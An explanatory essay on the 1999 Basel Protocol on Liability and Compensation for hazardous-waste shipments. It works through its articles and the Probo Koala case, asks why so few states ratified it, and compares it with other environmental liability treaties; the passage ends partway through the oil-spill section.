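# The 1999 Basel Liability Protocol and the weak uptake of international liability treaties

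## What the 1999 Protocol provides

The Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation, a treaty adopted in December 1999, would make exporters and disposers of hazardous waste pay for the damage their shipments cause. It is not in force because it needs 20 parties and has 12, according to the depositary's record, the United Nations' *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation* listed the same 12 parties in May 2026. No court has applied the Protocol, so its text is the main evidence of how it would work.

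### The Basel Convention and its Article 12

The Protocol supplements the 1989 Basel Convention, which governs the international trade in hazardous waste. Thommessen, a Norwegian law firm, counts 191 states as parties to the Convention. Governments wrote the Convention after a series of dumping scandals in the 1980s. In one, which began in 1986, a private company exported 14,000 tons of toxic incinerator ash for the city of Philadelphia on a ship called the Khian Sea. Albers (2015) describes the voyage in *Responsibility and Liability in the Context of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*. Several ports turned the ship away, and in spring 1988 the crew declared the ash as fertilizer and unloaded about 4,000 tons on a beach in Haiti. The rest probably went into the Indian Ocean. American courts jailed two executives for the dumping at sea, but no one was liable for cleaning up the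 beach, and most of the ash there stayed in Haiti until 2000.

The Convention regulates this trade mainly through paperwork. Its central rule, prior informed consent, is in Article 4 of the treaty text, the Centre for International Law's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (1989). A state must not let hazardous waste leave its territory unless the importing state has agreed in writing to that specific shipment. The notifier must therefore send the importing state a formal notice beforehand. The notifier may be the exporter, the firm that produced the waste (the generator), or the exporting state. A shipment without notice or consent is illegal traffic, which the parties must treat as a crime.

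The Basel Convention itself does not give an injured person a claim against anybody. Article 12 only obliges the parties to cooperate on a liability protocol "as soon as practicable". According to the Convention's secretariat, a working group started on the elements of a protocol in 1989, negotiations opened in 1993, and the parties adopted the Protocol on 10 December 1999. The secretariat says the Protocol was meant to address developing countries' concern that they lacked the money and technology to cope with illegal dumping and accidental spills.

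The Protocol is a civil liability treaty. It lets victims sue private parties for compensation in national courts, under rules that the member states have agreed. Article 16 does not change the rules on state responsibility, under which a state must answer for its own breaches of international law, usually before an international court or in dealings with another state.

A state that signs such a treaty is bound by its rules only if it later ratifies it. A state that has not signed can join by acceding. Thirteen states signed the Protocol before the signature period closed in December 2000, but only Colombia ratified it; the other eleven parties acceded. The Protocol would enter into force on the ninetieth day after the twentieth state joined. Even then, the secretariat points out, countries whose courts cannot apply treaties directly would need to pass legislation before victims could rely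 on the Protocol.

### Who pays, and for what

The *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation* (Centre for International Law, 1999) has 33 articles and two annexes. It applies from when the waste is loaded onto a ship, truck or train in the exporting state until the disposer has given notice that disposal is complete. It covers both legal and illegal shipments.

Article 2 defines damage. Victims can claim for death or injury, and for loss of or damage to property, unless the property belongs to the liable party. People who earn a living from the environment can claim lost income, so a fisherman could recover the value of a lost catch. The definition also includes the cost of preventive measures, such as emergency clean-up, and the cost of restoring the environment, but only for restoration measures that someone has taken or will take. If nobody tries to restore a poisoned lagoon, the Protocol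 provides no compensation for the harm to the lagoon itself, although people could still claim income they lose because of it. On the high seas, the Protocol covers only death or injury, property damage and preventive measures.

Article 4 imposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, on one designated party at each stage, a technique lawyers call channelling. The notifier is liable until the disposer takes possession of the waste, after which the disposer is liable. If the exporting state did the notifying, or nobody did, the exporter takes the notifier's place. An importer can also be liable for the first stage if only the importing state has classed the waste as hazardous. A carrier is never strictly liable merely for carrying the waste. A generator is strictly liable only if it is also the notifier or exporter, and critics count this limit among the Protocol's main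 weaknesses.

The strictly liable party has four defences, and it must prove the one it relies on:

- armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection caused the damage;
- a natural event that was exceptional, inevitable, unforeseeable and irresistible caused it;
- it resulted wholly from obeying a compulsory order of a public authority in the state where the damage occurred;
- it resulted wholly from the intentional wrongdoing of a third party, which may be the victim.

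The word "wholly" narrows the last two considerably. An exporter who picked a disreputable contractor would struggle to show that the contractor's misconduct alone caused the damage.

Article 5 adds fault-based liability, which can fall on anyone, including a generator, broker or carrier. The claimant has to show that the defendant broke the national rules implementing the Convention, or acted wrongfully with intent, recklessness or negligence. This is a heavier burden of proof than under strict liability, but the claimant can recover more, because Article 12 of the Protocol sets no financial limit on fault-based liability, while strict liability is always capped.

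Article 13 requires victims to sue within five years of when they knew, or reasonably should have known, of the damage, and no later than ten years after the incident. A victim whose cancer first appears in the twelfth year therefore cannot claim under the Protocol.

Article 14 requires every strictly liable party to hold insurance, a bond or another financial guarantee for as long as claims remain possible. An exporter may therefore need a decade of cover for a single shipment. The exporter includes proof of cover with the notification, while the disposer gives proof to the authorities of the importing state. Victims may sue the insurer directly, which protects them if the exporter has gone bankrupt or disappeared. A state can, however, opt out of direct claims when it joins.

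The Protocol has no compensation fund of the kind that exists for oil spills. If the liable party's money does not cover the damage, Article 15 only permits extra measures "using existing mechanisms" and requires the parties to keep the need for a new mechanism under review.

A claimant may sue in the state where the damage occurred, where the incident occurred, or where the defendant lives or has its main place of business, provided that state is a party (Article 17). Under Article 21, every other party must enforce a final judgment from one of these courts unless there was fraud, the defendant did not receive fair notice, the judgment conflicts with an earlier one, or enforcement would violate the enforcing state's public policy. The enforcing court may not reopen the merits. Article 21 may be the most valuable article in the treaty for a victim in a poor country suing a trader whose assets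 are in Europe.

### When only one state has joined

The Protocol's coverage depends on which states are parties. The damage must normally occur in the territory of a party, and Article 3(3) distinguishes between incidents before and after the disposer takes possession of the waste. If the importing state is a party and the exporting state is not, the Protocol covers only damage from incidents after the disposer takes possession, so it does not cover a drum that bursts in the importing state's own port before then. If only the exporting state is a party, the Protocol covers only damage from incidents before the disposer takes possession. If neither state is a party, the Protocol does not apply.

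Another exception concerns Article 11 agreements, the separate waste-trade deals that the Convention allows states to make with each other. Damage in the territory of a state with such a deal can fall outside the Protocol if the state has given formal notice and another liability regime in force there fully meets or exceeds the Protocol's objective.

### The money: Annex B

National law sets the financial limit, the most that a strictly liable party can be required to pay for one incident. Annex B sets only the minimum for that limit. Its amounts are in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. One SDR was worth roughly $1.50 in 2006.

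| Size of shipment | Lowest limit a state may set for the notifier, exporter or importer | Floor per tonne at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 tonnes | 1 million SDR | 200,000 SDR |
| Over 5, up to 25 tonnes | 2 million SDR | 80,000 SDR |
| Over 25, up to 50 tonnes | 4 million SDR | 80,000 SDR |
| Over 50, up to 1,000 tonnes | 6 million SDR | 6,000 SDR |
| Over 1,000, up to 10,000 tonnes | 10 million SDR | 1,000 SDR |
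| Over 10,000 tonnes | 10 million SDR plus 1,000 SDR for each additional tonne, up to 30 million | 1,000 SDR (at 30,000 tonnes) |

The floor for the disposer is 2 million SDR per incident, whatever the tonnage. For a cargo of 14,000 tonnes, about what the Khian Sea carried, the floor would be 14 million SDR for the exporter and 2 million SDR for the disposer. Interest and legal costs are additional.

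A state may set its limit far above these figures. However, compulsory insurance need only cover the minimum, so a higher national limit would not by itself increase the money guaranteed for a claim. The Protocol's parties are supposed to review the amounts regularly, but they cannot hold their first meeting until the Protocol is in force.

### A worked example: the Probo Koala

In August 2006 the tanker Probo Koala delivered toxic liquid waste to Abidjan, the largest city of Côte d'Ivoire. Amnesty International and Greenpeace Netherlands trace how it got there in *The toxic truth* (2012). Trafigura, an oil trading company, had bought cheap, unrefined gasoline and washed it with caustic soda on board the ship in the Mediterranean, leaving a hazardous residue. A port company in Amsterdam began unloading the residue, but after noticing the stench and testing the waste, it raised its price from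 €27 to €1,000 per cubic metre. Trafigura refused to pay and had the waste pumped back aboard. After stops in Estonia, Togo and Nigeria, the ship reached Abidjan on 19 August, where Trafigura hired Compagnie Tommy, which had held its licence for barely five weeks. Truck drivers dumped the waste at an open city dump and, after that site closed because of the smell, at about 18 places around the city.

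Disposal in the Netherlands would have cost about $620,000, and Tommy offered to do the job for $17,000, according to allAfrica's *Twenty Years After Probo Koala, Africa Still Grapples With 'Waste Colonialism'* (2026). Ivorian authorities put the deaths at 15 to 17, and more than 100,000 people sought treatment.

The Protocol played no part in what followed, because it was not in force and neither Côte d'Ivoire nor the Netherlands had joined it. If it had been in force and both had joined, the exporting state would most plausibly have been the Netherlands. The residue was produced at sea, where there may be no exporting state, and reloading it in Amsterdam made the voyage an export from a state's territory. Dutch courts took a similar view when they convicted Trafigura Beheer BV, the group's Dutch holding company, of illegally exporting the waste and fined it €1 million.

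Because there was no proper notification, the exporter, presumably Trafigura Beheer, would have been strictly liable until Tommy took possession of the waste. The load was 528 cubic metres, the figure in the judgment of the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights in *LIDHO and Others v. Republic of Côte d'Ivoire* (2023), and allAfrica gives its weight as more than 500 tonnes. It would have exceeded 1,000 tonnes only if the liquid were almost twice as dense as water. For a shipment of 50 to 1,000 tonnes, the cap on the exporter's liability could not have been lower than 6 million SDR, or about $9 million.

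The victims probably could not have claimed even that without proving fault. Tommy had the waste when it was dumped, so strict liability had probably passed to Tommy, with a floor of 2 million SDR, about $3 million. A firm charging $17,000 for the job was unlikely to have that sum and quite possibly had no insurance. The Protocol's check on insurance relies on the documents that accompany a lawful shipment, so a trader who skips the notification also avoids the check.

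The actual payments were far larger. In February 2007 Trafigura agreed to pay the Ivorian state 95 billion CFA francs (about $195 million). According to the African Court's judgment, 73 billion of this was for damage to the state and the victims and 22 billion was for clean-up. In 2009 the company settled a civil claim brought in London by some 30,000 people for £30 million (about $45 million), without admitting liability. The two payments total around $240 million, nearly 27 times the exporter's floor and 80 times the disposer's. The clean-up share alone was about five times the exporter's floor.

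These sums are an imperfect measure of the harm, because the 2007 deal also ended legal action by the Ivorian state against Trafigura. Three executives were released from detention the day after it was signed. Still, the gap is so wide that the minimum strict liability cover would have been a small part of any realistic bill.

The victims would have had a better claim under Article 5. Internal emails that emerged in the London case indicate that Trafigura knew beforehand that the residue would be hazardous and hard to dispose of, and its Dutch conviction was for concealing the residue's harmful character as well as exporting it illegally. Trafigura denies that the dumping was its fault. If a court had found it at fault, no financial limit would have applied, and a judgment from Abidjan would have been enforceable in the Netherlands.

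If Côte d'Ivoire alone had joined, the Protocol would still have applied under Article 3(3), because the dumping happened after the disposer took possession of the waste. Victims could have sued Tommy under strict liability and, on a natural reading of Article 5, Trafigura for fault, but the Netherlands would have had no duty under the Protocol to enforce the judgment. If the Netherlands alone had joined, victims would have had no claim under the Protocol, because the damage was in Côte d'Ivoire.

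More liability would not have guaranteed that money reached the people who were ill. Amnesty International and Greenpeace Netherlands report that thousands could not get into the government's compensation scheme, and that about 6,000 of the London claimants went unpaid after a group falsely claiming to represent them gained control of part of the settlement. The Protocol has no article on out-of-court settlements or how to distribute them.

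The victims later succeeded through state responsibility. Three human rights groups brought a case against Côte d'Ivoire, not Trafigura, before the African Court, which ruled in 2023 that the state had violated the rights to life, health and a satisfactory environment, according to Amnesty International's *Protecting the environment and people's right to health against actions by corporates* (2024). The court ordered a compensation scheme drawing on the 2007 settlement and state funds, according to *Trafigura Clients*, a page by the claimants' law firm, Leigh Day. In August 2026, allAfrica reported that victims were still waiting for the scheme.

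It is also unclear whether the Convention covered this waste. Article 1(4) excludes waste from the "normal operations of a ship" where another treaty covers its discharge, which in practice means MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. The Protocol uses the Convention's definition of waste, so it does not cover anything the Convention excludes. In Amsterdam, Trafigura had declared the residue as ordinary tank washings, which would suggest that the exclusion applied. Robin des Bois (2006), a French environmental group, concluded three weeks after the dumping that the Convention did not apply. Amnesty International UK, however, calls the cargo hazardous waste under the Convention.

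Amnesty's argument is stronger. Washing gasoline with caustic soda is a refining process that Trafigura had earlier carried out on land, and a ship does not need it to sail. Robin des Bois was writing before the company's emails became public. Later case law tends to support Amnesty's view, though on different facts. Hill Dickinson's *Ship waste, marine casualties and regulatory requirements* describes a dispute over waste from a ship damaged on the high seas, in which a German court held that such waste does not come from a ship's "normal" operation. In the same dispute, the European Court of Justice treated Article 1(4) as an exception to the consent procedure, and courts tend to read exceptions narrowly. The Convention's parties evidently thought the boundary was unclear. According to the Basel Convention's secretariat, they began work after the Abidjan dumping on how the Convention and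 MARPOL fit together and whether some waste is covered by neither.

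## Why too few states ratified it

### Who signed and who joined

Ten of the Protocol's 13 signatories are European: Denmark, Finland, France, Hungary, Luxembourg, Monaco, North Macedonia, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The other three are Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. Seven of the 13 signed in the first eight days of December 2000, just before the deadline. None of the European signatories has ratified the Protocol, and Colombia did not ratify it until July 2008, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's depositary record, *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage Resulting from Transboundary Movements*.

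Of the 11 parties that acceded, seven are African, starting with Ethiopia in October 2003. The other four are in the Middle East, including the State of Palestine, whose accession in April 2019 is the most recent. None of the protocol's 12 parties belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, when it joined the protocol. The Dutch Treaty Database listed no new parties as of late August 2026.

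Seven of the 12 states had joined by September 2005. During this early period, the secretariat held regional workshops to promote ratification. The Basel Convention website lists six of these workshops.

| Years | Workshops | States that joined |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | None | Ethiopia |
| 2004 | Buenos Aires (June), San Salvador (June–July), Addis Ababa (August–September) | Botswana (June), Togo (July), Syria (October) |
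| 2005 | None | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ghana, Liberia |
| 2006 | Warsaw (January), Yogyakarta (May), Cairo (November–December) | None |
| 2007–2009 | None | Republic of the Congo, Colombia, Yemen |
| 2010–2026 | None | Saudi Arabia (2013), State of Palestine (2019) |

The Addis Ababa workshop is the most likely to have had an effect, since three African states joined in the following 13 months. But Ethiopia and Botswana had joined before the first workshop, and Togo joined two months before the one in Addis Ababa. No central or eastern European state ratified after the Warsaw workshop, although Hungary and North Macedonia had already signed. No south-east Asian state joined after the Yogyakarta workshop. Colombia ratified four years after the two Latin American workshops. The dates alone cannot show whether any government joined because of a workshop.

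The workshops were also meant as a way to exchange information on the difficulties states had with ratifying, according to a draft decision in the Basel Convention Secretariat's *Compilation of draft decisions forwarded by the Open-ended Working Group* (2004). The draft thanks Switzerland for helping to pay for two of them. Switzerland was the first state to sign the Protocol, in March 2000, but has not ratified it. The draft also tells the secretariat to keep consulting on insurance and the financial limits, which suggests that governments were complaining about both.

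### The bargain of December 1999

Those complaints were not new. When 115 parties to the Convention met in Basel on 6 December 1999, a working group had already held ten sessions without settling the exemptions, the financial limits or the compensation fund. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, followed the final week closely in its *Summary report, 6–10 December 1999* (1999).

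Colombia, supported by South Africa, Peru and Morocco, wanted compulsory contributions to one of the Convention's trust funds, which could help compensate victims. The United States, an observer because it had never ratified the Convention, said this would require amending the Convention, but Uruguay disagreed. Austria stressed that the fund was voluntary, and it remained so. The conference allowed the secretariat to spend donations on emergencies and, once the Protocol is in force, on compensation up to the Protocol's limits. France pledged 500,000 francs, and Denmark, Finland and Switzerland promised to match their ordinary contributions to the fund. Zambia, speaking for the African ministers, called the result weak because it created no mandatory fund, but said they would accept it as a compromise.

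The exemption for Article 11 agreements caused more distrust. Three months earlier, at the last working-group session in Geneva, Germany and Austria had reportedly said they never wanted the Protocol and would not ratify it without a way to opt out. Singh (1999), who reported the remark in *Environment*, wrote that developing countries asked what reason they would have to ratify if rich states could opt out.

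In Basel, Colombia tried to limit the exemption to agreements that matched the Protocol article by article on strict liability, fault, financial limits, time limits, insurance and enforcement. It failed, and the final test refers only to the Protocol's general objective. According to *Talking in riddles* (2000), in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, New Zealand and the United States vigorously defended the exemption. None of the six signed the Protocol, and neither did Germany or Austria. Austria had told the meeting that the exemption was not a way to opt out, because a state could do that by not signing.

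The financial limits came closest to stopping the Protocol. Australia objected that Annex B set a minimum for each national cap but no maximum, and that insurance for bulk shipments of recyclable waste would become unobtainable. The United States, the Netherlands and South Korea supported Australia. Sweden, Germany, Belgium and Japan did not want to renegotiate the limits, and Denmark, Colombia and Honduras joined the European Community in arguing that the Protocol was meant to protect people and the environment, not to reduce insurers' risks. Rich countries were on both sides. The delegates kept Annex B and added an article that let the next conference change the amounts before the Protocol entered into force.

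At the closing session, Australia said the text contained "serious deficiencies", Russia reserved its position, and Malaysia complained of heavy burdens on developing countries that export waste. The parties still adopted the Protocol by acclamation, which committed their governments to very little. Down To Earth reports that many delegates preferred any agreement to none, and the conference also marked the Convention's tenth anniversary.

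Campaigners objected instead that a generator could avoid strict liability by hiring a broker to notify and export the waste. Roger Kluck of Greenpeace International warned that industries would hand their waste to brokers who might not be able to pay. The Basel Action Network, a Seattle campaign group, argued that this would even encourage exports, because a firm could escape liability at home by sending its waste abroad. It also pointed out that poisons may leak from a dump long after disposal is complete, when the Protocol no longer applies.

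The point about brokers is partly right, because victims would still be exposed in a case like the Probo Koala's. But compulsory insurance means that even a broker with no assets should have cover for the minimum in Annex B, and a generator that carelessly chose a bad broker might be liable for fault. The gap also doesn't explain well why industrialised states failed to ratify, since sparing generators made the Protocol cheaper for the countries where most of them are based.

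### Why the exporting states stayed out

The American legal scholar Noah Sachs gives the fullest general explanation in *Beyond the Liability Wall* (2008). He writes that more than a dozen civil liability treaties exist but few have entered into force. He blames conflicting interests between developed and developing states, high transaction costs for little expected benefit, and terms too onerous for states to accept.

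The conflict-of-interests explanation fits the industrialised states well. They got what they wanted on the fund and largely on the exemption, yet none has ratified, so a better bargain on those two points would probably not have been enough.

A simpler reason is that states already had their own laws. The legal scholar Choksi made this argument about the United States. American law already required the importing country's consent to waste shipments and imposed joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. Most of the waste trade among likely members would also have fallen under the Article 11 exemption. On this view, the United States had no reason to ratify a weaker and narrower rule that would also require new domestic legislation.

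The United States is a poor test of the argument about existing law, because it would have had to join the Convention first. It also had other doubts. Daniel Fantozzi, a State Department official, told Down To Earth that ratification would be a very serious question if the Protocol "unreasonably choked off" trade in harmless recyclables. But the argument about existing law applies just as well to Europe. Philippe Roch, the Swiss official who presided over the conference, said the OECD countries did not need the Protocol because they had their own system. He meant this as a reason to adopt it for the sake of developing countries, but it also explains why no European parliament has treated the Protocol as urgent. It does not explain why ten European governments signed, since they already had those laws in 2000. They probably signed to show support without committing to much.

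Sachs's third roadblock is onerous terms, which mostly means insurance. Sachs notes that states often cite high financial limits and a lack of domestic insurance as reasons for not ratifying liability treaties. Annex B partly supports this objection. It sets the minimum cover by weight, regardless of how dangerous or valuable the cargo is, so a 10,000-tonne load of cheap scrap that counts as hazardous needs 10 million SDR of cover, ten times the 1 million required for a five-tonne load of concentrated poison. Australia's complaint about the missing maximum is weaker, at least as a point about insurance. The compulsory policy has to cover only the minimum, so an insurer can know the size of that risk, and the exporter bears the uncapped liability above it.

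The evidence on whether insurers would have sold the cover is mixed:

- In May 1999 a headline in the Basel Action Network's *Toxic Trade News (1999)* called insurers "wary" of the agreement. By 10 December another called them ready to meet the demand.
- A survey presented to a meeting of the Convention's parties indicated that insurers could handle any increase, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Insurers ready for new pollution coverage*.
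- Switzerland told the negotiators that the scale in Annex B drew on the secretariat's consultations with the insurance industry, as recorded in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 1999* (1999).
- The matter was still open years later. InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties, lists a decision on the Protocol's insurance requirement from September 2007.

Insurers abroad are little help to an exporter if those in its own country do not offer the cover. Insurance may therefore have been a real obstacle for poorer exporting countries but a weak excuse for rich ones. Chile, which signed the Protocol but never ratified it, had considered who would pay. It declared on signing that it understood the Protocol to leave exporters free to negotiate the cost of insurance with importers or disposers.

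### Why most importing states stayed out too

The Protocol enters into force once any 20 states, rich or poor, have joined. It could have been in force for years if eight more developing countries had become parties. Africa has more than 50 states, and many of them wanted the Protocol, but only seven are parties. A conflict between rich and poor states does not explain why so few African states joined.

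Disappointment with the text may have kept some states out. In a 2003 article on civil liability regimes, the lawyer Daniel listed features that discouraged states from joining. The Protocol was complex to implement, especially in its scope and its treatment of Article 11 agreements. It left maximum limits on liability to national law, had no permanent and adequate compensation fund, and channelled liability to people who might not have operational control of the waste.

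The lack of a fund fits the ratification record fairly well as an explanation for low uptake. Of the four states that asked for compulsory contributions, only Colombia has joined. The Gambia, China, Nigeria and Senegal pressed for stronger wording on a future fund, and none of them has joined. Zambia, which spoke for the African ministers, has not joined either. Seven other African states did accept the Protocol without a fund, but its absence may have removed the main attraction for some states.

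The effect of the Protocol's complexity on ratification is harder to test. The secretariat produced an article-by-article instruction manual, which indicates that governments needed help. A small environment ministry would have to set financial limits, check insurance certificates and persuade a justice ministry to change the rules on foreign judgments. But the 12 parties include some of the world's poorest countries, while Sweden and the United Kingdom, which have plenty of lawyers, did not join. Complexity could still have delayed a government that saw little to gain from joining.

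Low expected benefits, part of Sachs's second roadblock, seem to be the main reason so few states ratified the Protocol. The cost of negotiating cannot have deterred any state after 1999, because governments had already paid it. They still faced the cost of implementation, and Article 3(3) makes the benefit of ratifying depend on what other states do.

If a country that imports waste from states outside the Protocol joins alone, strict liability falls mainly on its own disposers, each of which needs a guarantee of at least 2 million SDR. The country could impose the same duty through an ordinary law. An ordinary law could not make foreign courts enforce the country's judgments or make foreign authorities check an exporter's insurance, but the Protocol provides for these only where the exporting state has joined too.

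Suppose that claims against insured exporters would be worth 10 units a year to an importing country if every country that sends it waste joined the Protocol, and that implementing the Protocol costs it 2 units a year. If the benefit rises in proportion to the share of its imported waste that comes from parties, joining is worthwhile only when that share exceeds one fifth. For most importing countries the share is probably far lower, because no European or North American exporting country has joined.

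The Convention further reduces the benefit of joining the Protocol. Under Article 6(11), quoted in the Basel Convention's *Insurance, bond, guarantee*, shipments must already carry any insurance, bond or other guarantee required by the importing state or any transit state that is a party to the Convention. A government worried about uninsured waste can therefore demand cover without joining the Protocol, although it would not get the Protocol's rules on strict liability or enforcement.

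Importing states also cannot draw exporting states in by joining first. Each new importing party makes the Protocol more useful to victims but also more expensive for an exporting state to join, because that state's firms would be strictly liable in more territory. They would have to buy insurance while competitors in non-member states did not, and most of the protection would go to people abroad.

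Twelve states joined anyway, probably in part because the Protocol's duties do not bind anyone until it is in force. Ghana has been a party since 2005 and has never had to check an insurance certificate under it. Syria may have joined the Protocol as an addition to another agreement. Its declaration in the United Nations Treaty Collection refers to its accession to "the Amendment and the Protocol" together. The amendment is presumably the Ban Amendment to the same Convention, whose history is a useful check on all these explanations.

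### What the Ban Amendment rules out

The Convention's parties adopted the Ban Amendment in September 1995. It prohibits EU and OECD members and Liechtenstein from exporting hazardous waste to countries outside this group, whether for final disposal or recycling. The amendment has been in force since 5 December 2019, though some older scholarship describes it as short of ratifications.

States ratified the Ban Amendment slowly, but never as slowly as the Protocol. By the Basel conference of December 1999, a little over four years after its adoption, the amendment had 17 of the 62 ratifications then thought necessary. The Protocol had one party, Ethiopia, at the same point after its own adoption. The amendment entered into force after 24 years. The Protocol was adopted nearly 27 years ago and has gained one party since January 2013.

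The Ban Amendment entered into force even though it needed about three times as many ratifications as the Protocol, so the Protocol's threshold of 20 was not too high in itself. The amendment's success also shows that the Convention's parties were willing to accept some new binding rules on waste. The EU, Denmark and Norway all called for the ban to enter into force, although it would burden their own waste exporters. The amendment succeeded despite disagreement among the parties. At the 1999 conference, India argued that the ban might hold back India's recycling industry, and Brazil wanted the list of exporting countries to depend on technical capacity, not on wealth.

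The comparison does not rule out the other explanations, because the amendment requires much less of a legal system than the protocol does. Officials who already process export notifications can refuse them without an insurance market, a national liability cap or new rules on foreign judgments. An exporting state that ratifies also stops its own shipments, even if the importing state has not ratified.

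The ban may also have reduced support for the Protocol. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin suggested in 1999 that governments had first seen liability rules as protection against a trade they had not prohibited, and that the demand for these rules became less pressing as the ban advanced. This would help explain why developing countries that fought for the Protocol were slow to join it. Since 2019, much of the trade the Protocol was written for has been illegal under the amendment.

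## How other international liability treaties have fared

The Basel Protocol has more parties than the two treaties most like it, the 1993 Lugano Convention and the 2003 Kiev Protocol, which have one ratification between them. Those treaties also set out to make private firms pay for environmental damage across a wide range of industries. Treaties confined to a single industry, mainly shipping and nuclear power, have done much better.

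| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Parties | Who is liable | Compulsory insurance | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Protocol | 1999 | No | 12 (needs 20) | Notifier or exporter, then disposer | Yes | No |
| Lugano Convention (dangerous activities) | 1993 | No | 0 (needs 3) | Operator | Where national law finds it appropriate | No |
| Kiev Protocol (industrial accidents) | 2003 | No | 1 (needs 16) | Operator | Yes | No |
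| HNS Convention (chemicals at sea) | 1996, revised 2010 | From 29 November 2027 | 13 | Shipowner | Yes | Yes |
| Civil Liability Convention (tanker oil) | 1969, revised 1992 | 1975; revision 1996 | 145 (March 2025) | Shipowner | Yes | See next row |
| Fund Convention (tanker oil) | 1971, revised 1992 | 1978; revision 1996 | 122 (January 2026) | Oil receivers pay a levy | No | Yes |
| Bunkers Convention (ships' fuel oil) | 2001 | 2008 | Over 100 | Shipowner | Yes | No |
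| Paris Convention (nuclear) | 1960 | 1968 | 16 | Plant operator | Yes | Public money, under a separate treaty |
| Vienna Convention (nuclear) | 1963 | 1977 | Over 40 | Plant operator | Yes | No |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation (nuclear) | 1997 | 2015 | 11 | Plant operator | Yes | Public money |
| Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol (modified organisms) | 2010 | 2018 | Over 50 | Operator, as national law defines it | Left to national law | No |

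The counts for the Lugano, Kiev, bunker-fuel, nuclear and Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur treaties date from 2025. The table overstates how well liability treaties have fared because it leaves out some obscure failures, such as a 1989 convention on dangerous goods carried by road, rail and inland waterway, which never took effect.

### Lugano and Kiev

The Council of Europe drew up the Lugano Convention to cover almost any dangerous activity, from chemical plants to waste sites. Operators would be strictly liable, without a financial limit, for damage at home and abroad. According to the Council of Europe's *Convention on Civil Liability For Damage* (1993), eight states signed it on the day it opened: Cyprus, Finland, Greece, Iceland, Italy, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Portugal signed later. The convention needed only three ratifications to enter into force and did not get them, so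 a low threshold is not enough when governments don't want to join.

In 2001 the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) asked governments what was keeping them from joining the treaty, and eleven answered. Their replies, printed in UNECE's *Responses to the Questionnaire on the Convention on Civil Liability for Damage* (2001), are unusually direct evidence, since governments rarely explain in writing why they have not joined a treaty. Austria, Greece, Norway and Spain had waited to see what the European Union would do. Norway had also wanted to know what Denmark and Sweden thought.

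Sweden saw no absolute obstacle, but it disliked the 30-year period for bringing claims and the idea of compensating harm to the environment as such. The United Kingdom, which had abstained on the final text, called the definition of damage vague and complained that it covered landscape and heritage without excluding trivial harm. Switzerland thought the definition was fine but wanted to reform its own law first. Turkey had difficulty because its law gave only citizens a right to environmental information, while the Convention gave it to everyone. Croatia thought hardly anyone had heard of the treaty. Insurance was prominent in the arguments over the Basel Protocol, but here only Norway raised it as an obstacle, passing on its insurers' view that cover would be difficult to obtain.

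The states that waited for the EU ended up not joining. The European Commission rejected accession in February 2000, and in 2004 the EU instead adopted a directive that lets public authorities order polluters to clean up but gives private victims no claim for compensation.

UNECE had sent out the questionnaire because its members were considering their own liability treaty, with a recent disaster in mind. In January 2000, a dam failed at a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare, Romania, and released cyanide-laden water that flowed through Hungary and into the Danube. The resulting Kiev Protocol covers damage that an industrial accident in one member state causes in another through shared rivers and lakes. More than 20 states signed it, but only Hungary ratified it. One ratification cannot prove much, but Hungary is downstream of Baia Mare and had an obvious interest in making upstream operators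 pay.

### The chemicals convention that revived

The HNS Convention, which covers hazardous and noxious substances carried at sea, looked like another failure until April 2026. States adopted it in 1996 under the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. It extends the oil-spill system to more than 2,000 other substances, including acids, fertilizers and liquefied gas. The shipowner is strictly liable and must carry insurance. A fund financed by the firms that receive the cargo tops up the compensation, up to a total of 250 million SDR (about $360 million) per incident.

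The compensation fund was the main obstacle to ratifying the 1996 Hazardous and Noxious Substances Convention. The convention required receivers of packaged chemicals to contribute to the fund, so governments would have had to track huge numbers of drums and containers. Many governments also did not submit the cargo reports needed for the levy. The 2010 revision removed packaged goods from the levy, raised the limit on shipowners' liability for them instead, and made cargo reports a condition of joining.

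Even then, states joined slowly. The revised convention had eight parties at the end of August 2025, according to BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association that supports it. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden joined together at an event in London on 14 April 2026, bringing the total to the required twelve, according to IOPC Funds' *Entry into force of the 2010 HNS Convention in sight* (2026). Members' ports also had to receive at least 40 million tonnes of cargo subject to the levy, and the reported total was about 49.5 million, according to IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026). The requirements were met on 29 May 2026, with entry into force set for 29 November 2027, according to the IMO's formal notice, *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026). Finland became the thirteenth party in June 2026.

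The joint accession probably eased a competition problem that also affects the Basel Protocol. Antwerp, Rotterdam and Hamburg compete for cargo, and a levy on chemical importers at only one of them would give the others an advantage, which countries avoid by joining together. The four had also known for months that the others planned to join. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that four states reaffirmed their commitment to join at the IMO's assembly in November 2025.

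### How oil-spill compensation works

The liability regime for oil tankers grew out of the wreck of the Torrey Canyon, which spilled most of its crude oil cargo off Cornwall in 1967. According to *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund*, a chapter in a maritime law reference work, shipowners accepted strict liability on condition that their liability was limited and that cargo owners would bear the rest of the cost through an international fund.

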